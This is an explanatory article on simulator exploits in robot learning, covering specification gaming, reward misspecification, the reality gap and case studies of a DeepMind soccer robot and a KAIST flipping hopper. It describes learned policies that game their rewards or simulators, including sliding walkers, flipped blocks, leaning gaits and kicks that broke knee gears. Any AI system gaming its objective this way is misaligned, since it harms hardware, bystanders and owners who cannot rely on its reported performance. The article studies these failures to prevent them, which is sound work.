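# Simulator exploits in robot learning: those that fail on the real robot and those that work and cause harm

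## How robots are trained in simulation and what counts as an exploit

In robot learning, a branch of robotics, machines learn movements through practice or from examples instead of following hand-written rules for each one. A simulator exploit is behaviour that a robot learns in a physics simulator and that scores well there because the simulator is wrong or leaves something out. Some exploits depend on an effect that exists only in the simulator, such as a floor that pushes back too hard, so the real robot falls over or gets nothing done. Others also work on the real robot but strip gears, overheat motors or hit people nearby, because nobody included those harms in the simulator. These exploits have mattered to households since late 2025, when a company began taking orders for a humanoid robot that does chores.

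### Training a policy

A robot's *policy* is its learned controller, today usually a neural network. It takes in sensor readings (joint angles, the tilt of the body, sometimes camera images) and outputs motor commands many times a second. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a *reward* rather than from examples of correct commands. The reward is a formula, written by a programmer, that scores the robot's performance at every moment. It might add points for forward speed and subtract some for leaning over. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish, often with later rewards weighted slightly less than earlier ones.

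At the start, the network's parameters are random and the simulated robot flails. The simulator runs an episode, the program adds up the reward to get the return, and the learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make commands that led to a better return than expected more likely. This loop repeats millions of times, and nothing in it checks why a return was high. If a well-balanced gait earns 900 points and a gait that exploits an error in the friction calculation earns 950, training will move towards the one that exploits the error.

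Engineers train robots in simulation mostly to save time. A physical robot needs minutes for every repetition, whereas a computer can simulate huge numbers of them in seconds, as Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* explains. Simulated falls also do no damage. Figure, a Californian company that designs its robots partly for homes, trained a balance controller of 10 million parameters entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel environments, according to its *Introducing Helix 02*. The controller learned to imitate over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, so the engineers didn't have to write separate rewards for walking, turning and crouching. Rewarding a robot for matching human poses also discourages unnatural gaits, but doesn't by itself limit the force it uses or the heat it generates.

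After training, engineers copy the policy onto the real robot, where real sensors supply the readings and real motors receive the commands. In Figure's case, this happens 1,000 times a second.

### What the simulator computes

A simulator advances the world in jumps, each one *time step* long, typically a few thousandths of a second. Shorter steps are more accurate but take more computing, so the choice of step length is a compromise. This compromise matters at the speeds of modern robots. The Californian company 1X lists a hand speed of 8 metres per second on the product page for its home robot, *NEO*. A fingertip moving that fast covers 4 centimetres in a five-millisecond step. If the simulator checks for collisions only at the end of each step, the fingertip can be wholly in front of a window pane at one check and wholly behind it at the next.

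The *contact solver* computes the forces between bodies that touch. Real surfaces deform, stick and slip. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), describes how simulators commonly simplify this by letting bodies touch only at points, putting an imaginary spring and damper between them, or simplifying the law of friction. Under that law, a foot's sideways grip cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the force pressing it down, whichever way the foot pushes. If a solver enforces the limit separately along two perpendicular directions, which is easier to compute, a foot that pushes along the diagonal between them can get √2 times the permitted grip, about 41% too much. Training can then produce a robot that walks diagonally to use the extra grip, even though nobody designed a reward for doing so.

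An *actuator model* turns the policy's command into torque, the turning force at a joint. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, most simulators model a motor as instantly delivering exactly the torque commanded. A real motor lags, its gears have slack, very small commands may produce no movement, and its electronics strictly limit current and voltage. A policy that relies on suddenly reversing a joint can therefore perform very well in simulation but reverse the joint too late on the real robot.

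### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two quantities that people often confuse. The first, the *reality gap*, is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. Its main parts are a gap in dynamics (what happens next after a given command in a given state) and a gap in perception (what the sensors report). They measure the dynamics gap by how far the simulator's prediction of the next state diverges from the real one, averaged over states and commands from the real environment.

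The *performance gap* belongs to a particular policy. Write J(π) for the return that a policy π can expect. Then

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

A policy that scores 900 in simulation and 300 on the robot has a performance gap of 600. A larger mismatch between the simulator and reality does not necessarily widen this gap. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that a simulator can be wrong in many ways and still produce policies that transfer, provided the policies do not depend on the parts that are wrong.

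Both measures handle exploits poorly. The reality gap averages the simulator's errors, but training pushes the policy toward whichever error increases its reward. A simulator may be accurate for nearly everything a real robot does and badly wrong in one odd posture, and the policy ends up in that posture. The performance gap compares returns, so it misses any harm that the reward leaves out. A policy that is grinding down its gearbox can have a performance gap of nearly zero. The two kinds of exploit therefore need a formal test of their own.

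Simulators omit or simplify much that affects a real robot. They rarely model batteries, although motor torque depends on battery voltage, which sags under heavy load and with age and temperature. They usually omit wear too, although friction, fatigue and repetition gradually change a joint's stiffness and slack. They also usually omit heat, which alters how motors, sensors and batteries behave. Simulated people, where there are any, tend to be simple agents with preset paths and a few basic reactions to the robot. Real people are less predictable, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about them.

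The survey mainly treats wear and heat as changes in the robot that cause a policy's performance to drift. In physically valid exploits, the policy's movements also determine how fast the joint wears and how hot the motor gets.

Engineers have two standard ways of coping with the gap. One is *system identification*, which means measuring the real robot and setting the simulator's numbers to match. They record the robot making some movements, then adjust values such as masses, friction and delays until the simulated robot responds to the same commands in the same way. Aljalbout and colleagues consider this crucial to successful transfer in walking, navigation and object handling, and describe a recent trend towards repeating the measurement after each round of real trials. However, system identification doesn't correct the simulator's equations. If the simulator assumes a rigid arm and the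 real arm bends, no value for the mass will fix that, and engineers may instead train a second model to correct the simulator's predictions. The fit also depends on the recordings, and an exploit may well use a movement that nobody recorded.

In *domain randomization*, engineers allow for uncertainty in the simulator's parameters by training one policy across many versions of the simulator, with different friction, mass, delays, sensor noise or lighting, in the hope that reality will fall somewhere inside the range. A trick that works only at one value of friction then gets a poor average return, so training eliminates it. Some versions of the method widen the range automatically as the policy improves. Researchers have used domain randomization for some of the best-known results in the field, including champion-level drone racing, and Figure used it extensively for its balance controller.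 It does not filter out exploits that depend on something missing from every version of the simulator. For example, varying the friction cannot reveal a limit on wear that none of the versions include.

### Specification gaming and the two kinds of exploit

Simulator exploits are a kind of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming*, an essay from the AI company DeepMind, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a simulated arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but the reward was flawed. It depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk exploited a flaw in the simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding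 along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues count both as gaming because they take a task's specification to include the training environment as well as the reward.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the problem behind the sliding walker can also occur in the real world, even though the real world has no simulator bugs. The walker's designers had assumed something false about the physics, probably without noticing, and the learning algorithm found a solution that depended on this mistake. The same can happen wherever a designer assumes something untrue. They give the example of a traffic-routing system whose designers take for granted that the road network's software has no security holes. They add that better algorithms make the problem worse, since a weak learner may never find the intricate solution that a strong one does.

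This argument applies to the walker only by analogy, because the walker's slide would still fail on a real floor and the lesson is about how designers work. The argument applies much more directly when the false assumption is an omission. A simulator in which motors never heat up may contain no bug, in the sense that every equation in it is correct as far as it goes, but it lets a motor run at full power all day, which a real motor can't do.

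The two kinds of exploit differ roughly in whether they still work on the real robot. An *unphysical exploit* depends on an effect that occurs in the simulator but not on the real robot. For example, a home robot might learn to climb stairs by jamming its toe into the edge of each step, because the simulator pushes the foot strongly upward when it overlaps the step. A wooden staircase gives no such push, so the robot trips.

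A *physically valid exploit* also works on the real robot, but it exceeds an *unmodelled limit*, which is a real limit on wear, heat, force or people's safety that neither the simulator nor the reward represents. For example, the same imaginary robot might shut drawers by slamming them, which works both in simulation and in a real kitchen but wears out the arm. Wear can increase sharply with load. 1X rates the tendon drive that moves NEO's joints for 2,000,000 cycles at its nominal load and for 100,000 cycles at three times that load. At 1,000 cycles a day, a gentle movement at the nominal load would reach the drive's rating after about five and a half years, and a violent one at three times the load would reach it after 100 days. If the reward counts only closed drawers, nothing in training favours the gentle movement.

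Designers commonly subtract points from the reward for large or jerky commands, and some also penalise speed, acceleration or wasted power. These penalties probably prevent a fair number of physically valid exploits, though their usual purpose is to produce smooth motion that transfers well to the real robot. A penalty on jerkiness is at best a rough proxy for the fatigue life of a tendon or the force a child's hand can bear.

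A robot can fail on hardware without having exploited its simulator. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, speaks of a "blind gymnast" problem. As Hindustan Times describes it, a robot performs a routine brilliantly until an unexpected kerb, wall or small child interrupts it, and then it comes crashing down. The robot's training did not cover such obstacles, but the return it earned on a clear floor would have been about the same if the simulator's physics had been correct.

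### Household robots in late 2026

NEO, a humanoid 168 centimetres tall, has the fullest public specification of any home robot. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), gives its mass as 29.94 kilograms and its price as $20,000, or $499 a month. Its maker, 1X, trains with reinforcement learning in Isaac Lab, Nvidia's simulation software. In April 1X (2026) announced full-scale production at a factory in Hayward, California, with the first customer deliveries to follow within the year. It is unclear whether deliveries have begun; at the end of November, Dagens PS's *Robotmiljonären köper lyxstuga för 89 miljoner* found no confirmation that they had. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO will do only basic chores alone, and a 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset will steer it through the rest by appointment. In an early press trial,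 with a person steering, it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

Figure's home robot, the Figure 03, is in trials. Figure says the robot, which is covered in foam and soft textiles, is 9% lighter than the Figure 02, but does not give its mass in kilograms. In September 2026 the company published results from 30 homes that were new to the robots, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Dir.bg's *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот*.

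Weave Robotics' Isaac 1 is simpler, with wheels instead of legs and no fingers, and it folds laundry and tidies rooms, according to Popa's *Weave Robotics Isaac 1* (2026). Weave opened preorders in July at $7,999 or $449 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). Tau Robotics instead charges customers $60 an hour to bring a humanoid to clean their homes. Household use is still at an early stage. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that entertainment, data collection and research accounted for more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026.

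## A formal way to separate the two kinds

Write $J_s$ for the return that a policy earns in simulation and $J_r$ for the return it earns on the real robot. Write $C_r$ for the real harm that the reward does not count, such as stripped gears or bruised people, expressed in the same points as the reward. The policy's true value is then $J_r - C_r$. An engineer who has seen only the simulator expects $J_s$, so the policy falls short of that expectation by

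$$J_s - (J_r - C_r) = (J_s - J_r) + C_r$$

An unphysical exploit makes the first term large, because the return depended on something the real robot lacks. A physically valid exploit leaves the first term small and makes the second large.

This split combines published definitions, but none of the works it draws on states it in this form. The first term is the performance gap of Aljalbout and colleagues with its sign kept, since a robot that does better in reality than in simulation has not fallen short. Scoring harm separately from reward comes from constrained reinforcement learning, in which a policy must maximise its return while keeping a second total, the cost, under a fixed limit. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, define both totals separately for the simulator and for the place where the robot will work. In their setting engineers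 write the cost formula in advance, whereas $C_r$ has no such formula because it covers harm that nobody listed. In that respect it is closer to the "negative side effects" that Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) describe in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, which are unwanted effects that occur in addition to the intended ones.

An experiment on the four-legged Unitree Go1 robot shows why the two totals need to stay separate. In *SPiDR* (2025), As, Qu and colleagues trained policies in simulation to follow speed commands. They anticipated that legs swinging too far could knock together, so they added 1 to a separate total for every time step in which any joint came too near the end of its range. Some policies learned with ordinary domain randomization, and others learned with an added penalty wherever the randomized simulators disagreed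 about what would happen next. On the real robot, both groups lost a similar amount of reward compared with simulation. However, the policies from ordinary domain randomization broke the joint limit by a wide margin, although they had respected it in simulation, while those trained with the added penalty stayed within it. Someone comparing only returns would have rated the two groups about equal.

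Adding $C_r$ to a return requires a conversion rate between, say, worn gears and tidy rooms. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a task and its side effects may be measured in different units, which makes the trade-off hard to judge. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids the problem by requiring only that the cost stay under its limit. The sum above helps show where a shortfall comes from, but its exact size means little unless people agree on the conversion rate.

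### Four possible outcomes

The table gives invented scores for four policies that a home robot might learn in simulation for carrying laundry upstairs. All four look perfect in the simulator.

| Policy | $J_s$ | $J_r$ | $C_r$ | $J_s - J_r$ | Full shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: needs an upward push that real stairs don't give, and stalls | 100 | 5 | 2 | 95 | 97 |
| B: stamps on every step and overloads its ankle gears | 100 | 97 | 60 | 3 | 63 |
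| C: climbs sideways | 100 | 96 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| D: needs the same push as A, tries it at speed and falls on someone | 100 | 5 | 80 | 95 | 175 |

The full shortfalls are 97 for A and 63 for B. A task test records only whether the robot did the task, so A fails and B passes. Even an engineer who measured the real return in full would find gaps of 95 for A and 3 for B, and would conclude that B had transferred almost perfectly.

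Policy C makes the robot climb sideways, which nobody planned, but it works and damages nothing. C is not strictly an exploit, because a correct simulator would have given it about the same return. Policy D is an unphysical exploit like A and has the same return, but it injures someone. The kind of exploit a policy has found therefore doesn't determine how much harm it will do.

Returns separate A and D from B and C, but not A from D or B from C. Saisubramanian and colleagues make a related distinction between side effects that stop the machine from finishing its task and side effects that don't. They consider the first easier to identify and the second typically hard to identify at design time. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house.

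A large first term doesn't prove that a policy has exploited anything. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues note in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that simulators often underestimate friction, so a policy's commands are too weak to get the real robot moving. They also warn that wrong parameters can make the real robot's motion unstable, which endangers both the robot and people. Either failure can happen to a policy that was climbing the stairs as intended. A small $C_r$ doesn't mean much either, because all movement wears a gear a little. To call something an exploit, we must also show that the policy got its high simulated return from the error or the omission.

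### Why training inflates the first term

Training compares many policies in an imperfect simulator and keeps the highest-scoring one. The simulator's errors inflate some policies' scores, which makes those policies more likely to be selected. The winner of an auction tends to have overestimated the item's value for much the same reason. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call this effect *simulation optimisation bias* and define it precisely in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*.

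Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $\xi$ for the simulator's settings, such as masses, friction and delays. $J(\theta, \xi)$ is the return that the policy can expect under those settings. The engineer draws $n$ settings at random, and training maximises the average return over them, $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta, \xi)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

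The first part is the best score that training finds on its sample of simulators, averaged over all the samples it might have had. The second is the best average score that any single policy could get across all settings. The first part is at least as large as the second because, on any sample, the winning score is at least as high as the score of the policy that is best overall. This remains true after averaging over samples, and the average score of the best overall policy is the second part.

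A small invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose floors are rough or smooth with equal probability. One gait scores 100 on rough floors and 0 on smooth ones, another does the reverse, and a careful gait scores 60 on both. Training on one random floor always finds a gait that scores 100 on that floor. No gait averages more than 60 across both types, so the bias is 40. Two random floors match half the time, and training again finds a gait that scores 100. When they differ, the careful gait wins with 60. The average winning score is then 80, so the bias falls to 20.

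If the real floor is another random draw, the average value of $J_s - J_r$ is at least as large as the bias, because the trained policy can't do better on average than the best policy. In the example with one floor, the specialised gait averages 50 in reality, so the expected gap is 50. Muratore and colleagues prove that the average bias never grows as the engineer adds simulators, which is the mathematical case for domain randomization.

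They also tested the idea on two small machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball in the middle and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. Policies trained on a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation. On the hardware, they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained on randomized simulators mostly worked.

The inequality has two limits. First, it treats the real robot as one more draw from the same range of settings, which Muratore and colleagues acknowledge nobody can guarantee. If every version of the simulator wrongly pushes a foot upward when it overlaps a stair, averaging over a thousand versions doesn't remove that error. This case better fits the 2010 hypothesis of Koos and colleagues, recounted by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, that the best solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that are simulated poorly.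 Second, the inequality concerns only the reward, so it doesn't account for harm that the reward leaves out.

### Why training can add uncounted harm

The second term can arise even when the simulator's physics has no errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses objectives that include only some of the things a person cares about. The paper describes the world by a list of attributes. For a home robot, these might be the tidiness of the rooms, the condition of the gears and the safety of the residents. The person's satisfaction rises strictly with every attribute, and the robot's objective rises strictly with every attribute it includes. Physical limits make the attributes compete, so giving up a little of one always leaves room for a little more of another. Each attribute $k$ has a lowest possible value, $b_k$.

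Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles at some state $s^*$, then $s^*_k = b_k$ for every attribute $k$ that the objective omits. If the robot's gears were in better condition than the worst possible, it could still raise its score by wearing them down a little more to tidy a little more, so it would not have settled.

This alone may not be a disaster, since the worst possible value of an omitted attribute might be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the outcome falls below any chosen level of satisfaction. First, the physically possible states that meet or exceed that level must form a compact set, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Second, the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute must be low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness at every level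 is necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

For a robot with limited motor torque, the compactness assumption is reasonable, because a house can get only so tidy and no amount of tidiness makes up for an unlimited injury. The assumption that attributes always compete is less certain. If the reward is higher for closing drawers faster, the robot can increase its return by pushing harder and wearing down its gears, but only until the motor reaches its maximum torque. If the reward is a flat amount for a closed drawer, there is no such tradeoff, since a slam and a gentle push earn the same. The theorem makes no prediction in that case, and training may settle on either.

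Limited torque matters most for the condition on lowest values, because it can cap the harm a robot does. Suppose the worst policy B could do was ruin its ankle gears, a loss of 60 points. Its owner would still be 37 points better off than with no robot, so the theorem's arbitrarily bad outcome could not occur. If B could also crush a child's foot, and the owner valued that at minus 1,000 points, the lowest possible value would be low enough for a very bad result. How reassuring a torque limit is therefore depends on the worst harm the robot can still do.

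Limiting torque also doesn't prevent large impact forces or wear. A hand that pushes with 50 newtons over half a metre gains 25 joules of energy, ignoring friction. If the end of the drawer's travel stops the hand within 5 millimetres, the average force is 5,000 newtons, a hundred times the original push. Part of that force goes back through the arm as transmission load, the torque that impacts send through a joint's gears. Wear can also accumulate over repeated pushes, even if each one stays within the limit.

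Both theorems also assume that the robot reaches the best achievable score or keeps improving without limit. Real training stops early, often at a local optimum. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign and that designers can usually fix the objective. They consider it unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. In their own model, catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence, and limiting an agent's capability by the right amount prevents it while keeping the agent useful. They give the example of an untrained humanoid, which would fall over and lie there. A 30-kilogram robot can hurt someone by falling over, although this is not the large-scale catastrophe they have in mind.

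The first theorem therefore predicts the direction of the harm better than its amount. If reducing an omitted attribute increases reward, training will tend to reduce it, and the hardware determines how far it can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot could hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, a suitably chosen objective would track the person's real satisfaction. A controller that caps contact force does something like this for one attribute, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell caution that doing it for a large and unknown set is hard.

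### When the label depends on how long one watches

The two terms can be separated cleanly only if the harm leaves the robot able to work. For example, suppose a gear is weaker than the designers realised. The simulator doesn't model the gear breaking, so both the dynamics and the reward leave out this weakness. A policy that slams drawers will earn its full return on the real robot until the gear strips, and almost nothing after that.

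Suppose each closed drawer earns one point, the gear strips after 3,000 drawers, and a replacement costs the equivalent of 500 points. After 1,000 drawers, $J_s$ and $J_r$ are both 1,000. The only shortfall is the gear life already used, worth perhaps 167 points, so the policy looks like a physically valid exploit. After 10,000 drawers with no repair, $J_s$ is 10,000 and $J_r$ is 3,000. The first term is now 7,000 and the second is 500. By this point the simulated return depends on an unbreakable gear, which the simulator has and the real robot lacks, and that is the definition of an unphysical exploit. (The lost work belongs in the first term and the repair bill in the second. Counting the lost work in both would inflate the total.)

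Both labels are right for the period they describe, so a label is incomplete unless it states the period. Aljalbout and colleagues build a period into their definition of return, which adds up rewards to a final time step $T$ and multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Discounting can hide a late failure. At 50 commands a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward ten seconds away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. A gear that strips after an hour has no noticeable effect on the return, so comparing the simulated and real returns would show a perfect transfer.

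Tangri and Calliess deal with part of this problem. They give cost its own discount factor, $\gamma_c$, so that engineers can weigh distant harm more heavily than distant reward. They also allow for what happens after a trial ends. If a trial lasts $H$ steps and the cost of one step is at most $c_{\max}$, the unseen remainder can be no larger than

$$\frac{\gamma_c^{H}\, c_{\max}}{1 - \gamma_c}$$

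Their test adds this amount to the estimated cost before comparing it with the limit. With $c_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma_c = 0.999$, the largest possible total is 1,000. A trial of 1,000 steps leaves up to 368 of it unseen, while one of 5,000 steps, which lasts only 100 seconds at 50 steps a second, leaves less than 7. The remainder shrinks this fast because the discount factor gives later harm almost no weight, regardless of how long a gear lasts. Assessing wear on a gearbox over years of use would require a discount factor extremely close to 1, and a short trial would then leave most of the possible total unseen.

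The plate-and-pole experiments may contain a real example. Relative to simulation, all of the policies did worse on the pole than on the ball. Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause was effects that their simulator left out, such as heavy wear on the small plastic gear that drives the cart. If gear wear was the cause, then wear that somebody might have recorded as harm during earlier runs was lowering the return by the time of the test.

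For a household robot, the natural period is its expected service life, which no trial before sale can cover in full. By 1X's published ratings for NEO's tendon drive, a joint run at three times its nominal load for 1,000 cycles a day would still be within its rated life after a month of trials, with no loss of return. Damage starts much earlier than the loss of return. In the drawer example, the real return shows no loss until the 3,000th drawer, but a technician who opened the gearbox after the first few hundred might already find worn teeth.

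## Two robots on which both kinds appeared

In at least two published studies, engineers ran into both kinds of exploit on a single robot. One robot played soccer and the other did front flips, and both broke gears.

### A soccer robot that fell over and broke its knees

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) describes a small humanoid trained to play one-against-one soccer. The robot, a Robotis OP3, is 51 centimetres tall, weighs 3.5 kilograms and has 20 motorised joints. Its policy sets a target angle for every joint 40 times a second. It was trained entirely in the physics engine MuJoCo. Learning the basic skill of scoring goals took 580 days of simulated play, run in parallel over 158 hours.

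The reward was a weighted sum of several terms. A goal earned 1,000 points. At every time step, the robot also earned 0.1 points for each metre per second of forward speed and 0.05 for each metre per second of speed towards the ball. Rewarding speed led to two problems.

The first was a forward lean, which made the gait faster and more dynamic, but the real robot often lost its balance and fell on its front. The lean probably exploited unrealistic physics in the simulator, although Haarnoja and colleagues did not trace it to a particular error, and they give no speed for the leaning gait. One possible cause is that the simulated motors produced exactly the torque that the joint controller requested, whereas the real robot's behaviour depended so heavily on battery charge that it could play for only 5 to 10 minutes at a time. A robot that leans forward has to keep catching itself, so one weak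 or late step may make it fall.

Haarnoja and colleagues responded by rewarding an upright posture. The robot earned the full amount if its body tilted less than 0.2 radians (11.5 degrees), nothing beyond 0.4 radians (23 degrees), and a proportionate amount in between. In the final training stage, the full amount was 0.02 points per time step. A robot heading straight for the ball earned 0.15 points per time step for each metre per second of speed, so a steep lean would still have increased the total reward if it added more than about 0.13 metres per second, even ignoring any extra goals. Under the finished policy, the robot still leans forward somewhat.

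The second problem, damage to the knees, came from physically valid exploits. Dynamic gaits and hard kicks worked on the real robot, but the impacts of the feet against the ground and the ball often overloaded the knee joints and broke their gears. The simulator computed the forces of these impacts, but its gears could not break, and the reward did not yet include the load on them. Haarnoja and colleagues added a penalty on peaks of knee torque above 5 newton-metres, summed over time.

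That threshold is higher than the torque the knee motor can produce at any permitted voltage. ROBOTIS's specification, *XM430-W350*, gives the servo's maximum momentary torque as 4.1 newton-metres at the recommended 12 volts and 4.8 at 14.8 volts, the top of the permitted range. Haarnoja and colleagues limited the simulated motor to 4.1 newton-metres. The penalty therefore applies to loads from outside the motor, and a tighter limit on motor torque would not have replaced it.

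With both terms, the policy transferred well. The table compares it with the robot's existing routines for walking, turning, getting up and kicking.

| Behaviour | Existing routine, real robot | Learned policy, simulation | Learned policy, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.51 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 3.19 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.73 s | 0.93 s |
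| Ball speed, standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.12 m/s | 2.02 m/s |

The real robot walked slightly faster than the simulated one. In a longer test, where it had to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 of 50 in simulation. The robot turns by spinning on one corner of a foot, a technique nobody programmed. It fell in 3 of 13 turning trials, and the team left those out of the average turning speed, which therefore slightly overstates the policy's performance.

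The contribution of each fix is hard to judge. Haarnoja and colleagues tested the effect of removing other parts of the reward, but kept these two because they considered them necessary for transfer. They report that the final policies rarely broke knee gears, but not how many falls or broken gears occurred before and after the fixes.

The torque penalty covered only the knees, and other damage continued. The robots' performance degraded quickly, mainly because the hip joints worked loose or the joint-angle sensors drifted out of calibration. The team had to service the robots regularly, although it had already modified the hips to spread sideways loads and reduce fatigue breakages.

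### A one-legged robot that learned to flip

The other robot is little more than a leg. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) built it at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and trained it to do a front flip, as described in *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*. It weighs 12.45 kilograms, 7.6 of them in the thigh, and stands 89 centimetres tall with its knee straight. It has a knee, an ankle that tilts in two directions, and a flat foot about 20 centimetres long. Because it has no arms or second leg to help, it has to generate all its rotation by pushing off the ground.

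Kang and colleagues first needed a reward that produced a flip. They tried one common in earlier work on flips, which rewarded the forward rotation speed of the robot's body, in this case the thigh. The resulting policy rapidly folded and straightened the knee. The thigh reached 8.7 radians per second, but the calf's rotation cancelled the thigh's angular momentum, and the robot never left the ground.

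The simulator calculated the thigh's speed correctly, and a real leg making the same movement would have earned about the same reward, so this is neither kind of simulator exploit. The mistake was to treat the thigh's rotation as the whole robot's. In a comparable case from the soccer study, Haarnoja and colleagues rewarded only goals, without first teaching the robot to stand up and walk, and simulated robots learned to roll along the ground to the ball and knock it in with a leg.

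Rewarding the whole robot's angular momentum got the hopper off the ground but not all the way round. Angular momentum is rotation speed multiplied by moment of inertia, which is larger when the mass is spread out, so the policy kept the leg extended and turned slowly. Kang and colleagues therefore divided the inertia out again and rewarded

$$\omega_{\text{com}} = I_{\text{com}}^{-1} L_{\text{com}}$$

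where $L_{\text{com}}$ is the angular momentum about the centre of mass and $I_{\text{com}}$ is the moment of inertia of the whole robot in its current pose. The new policy pushed off hard and then folded its knee in the air, as a diver tucks. This raised its rotation speed from 7.4 to 10.6 radians per second, enough for a full turn.

### The torque-speed envelope

A flip demands high torque from joints that are already moving fast, and electric motors are weak at high speed. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model* derives the reason from two equations:

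$$V = iR + K\omega, \qquad \tau = K i$$

The supply voltage $V$ has two jobs. Part of it drives a current $i$ through the motor's resistance $R$. The rest cancels a voltage $K\omega$ that the motor itself generates when it spins at speed $\omega$, known as back-EMF. Torque $\tau$ is proportional to current, with the same constant $K$. Solving for torque gives

$$\tau = \frac{K}{R}\,(V - K\omega)$$

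so the available torque falls in a straight line as speed rises, and reaches zero at the speed where back-EMF uses up the whole supply. A separate limit on current, which protects the motor from overheating, caps the torque at low speeds. Together, the two limits enclose the torque-speed envelope, the combinations of torque and speed that the motor can deliver.

The documentation of Newton, another physics engine, puts the upper edge of the envelope into one line. If $\tau_0$ is the torque the motor could produce at a standstill without the current limit, $\omega_0$ the speed at which its torque runs out, and $\tau_{\text{lim}}$ the cap, then

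$$\tau_{\max}(\omega) = \min\!\left(\tau_0\left(1 - \frac{\omega}{\omega_0}\right),\; \tau_{\text{lim}}\right)$$

A hypothetical motor with $\tau_0 = 40$ newton-metres, $\omega_0 = 20$ radians per second and a torque cap of 25 newton-metres can deliver the full 25 newton-metres at 5 radians per second, 20 at 10, and only 10 at 15. Many simulators simply apply one fixed limit to torque and another to speed, which would allow 25 newton-metres at 15 radians per second, two and a half times what the motor can deliver.

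Kang and colleagues applied the envelope at every step of training. The policy outputs target joint angles, and a simple controller converts them into torques. If a torque lies outside the envelope at the motor's current speed, the simulator replaces it with the nearest permitted value before computing the motion.

Kang and colleagues trained a second policy with fixed motor limits to find out how much this mattered. It completed the flip in the simulator it had trained in, but in a simulator with the envelope, the motors delivered less torque than the policy commanded, both as the robot pushed off and as it folded its knee in the air. It rotated too slowly and landed before completing the turn. By the definition used here, this is an unphysical exploit, and its cause is much clearer than that of the soccer robot's lean, because only the motor limits changed between the two runs. They did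 not try this policy on the real hopper, and the envelope is itself a model, so the experiment shows only what would probably have happened on hardware. The policy trained with the envelope did complete the flip on the real robot, with measured torques close to the intended ones.

An earlier experiment at KAIST included the missing hardware test, but on a different robot. In *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a 45-kilogram four-legged robot to run, once with the envelope and once without. Both policies reached 6.5 metres per second in simulation. On a treadmill, the robot also reached 6.5 with the policy trained with the envelope. With the other policy, it reached 4.5 and fell at 5.

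Shin and colleagues also explain why clipping the torque changes what the policy learns. Raising a command beyond the envelope produces no extra torque, but the policy is still penalized for jerkiness if the command jumps suddenly. Training therefore makes these impossible commands less frequent.

The soccer robot's simulator had no such envelope, but the strong damping in its motor model had a partly similar effect. Haarnoja and colleagues got this damping by fitting the simulated motor to recordings of a real one. It removes about 1.1 newton-metres of torque for every radian per second of speed, while the specification sheet implies a decline of about 0.85 at 12 volts. The fit did not include the supply voltage, which may be why the policy performed so poorly as the battery drained.

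### The transmission load

The envelope limits what the motor applies to a joint, but it doesn't limit the force from the ground, which is what broke the hopper. In hardware trials, the robot completed one flip, then landed the second and fractured the sun gear in its ankle, the small central gear of a planetary gearbox.

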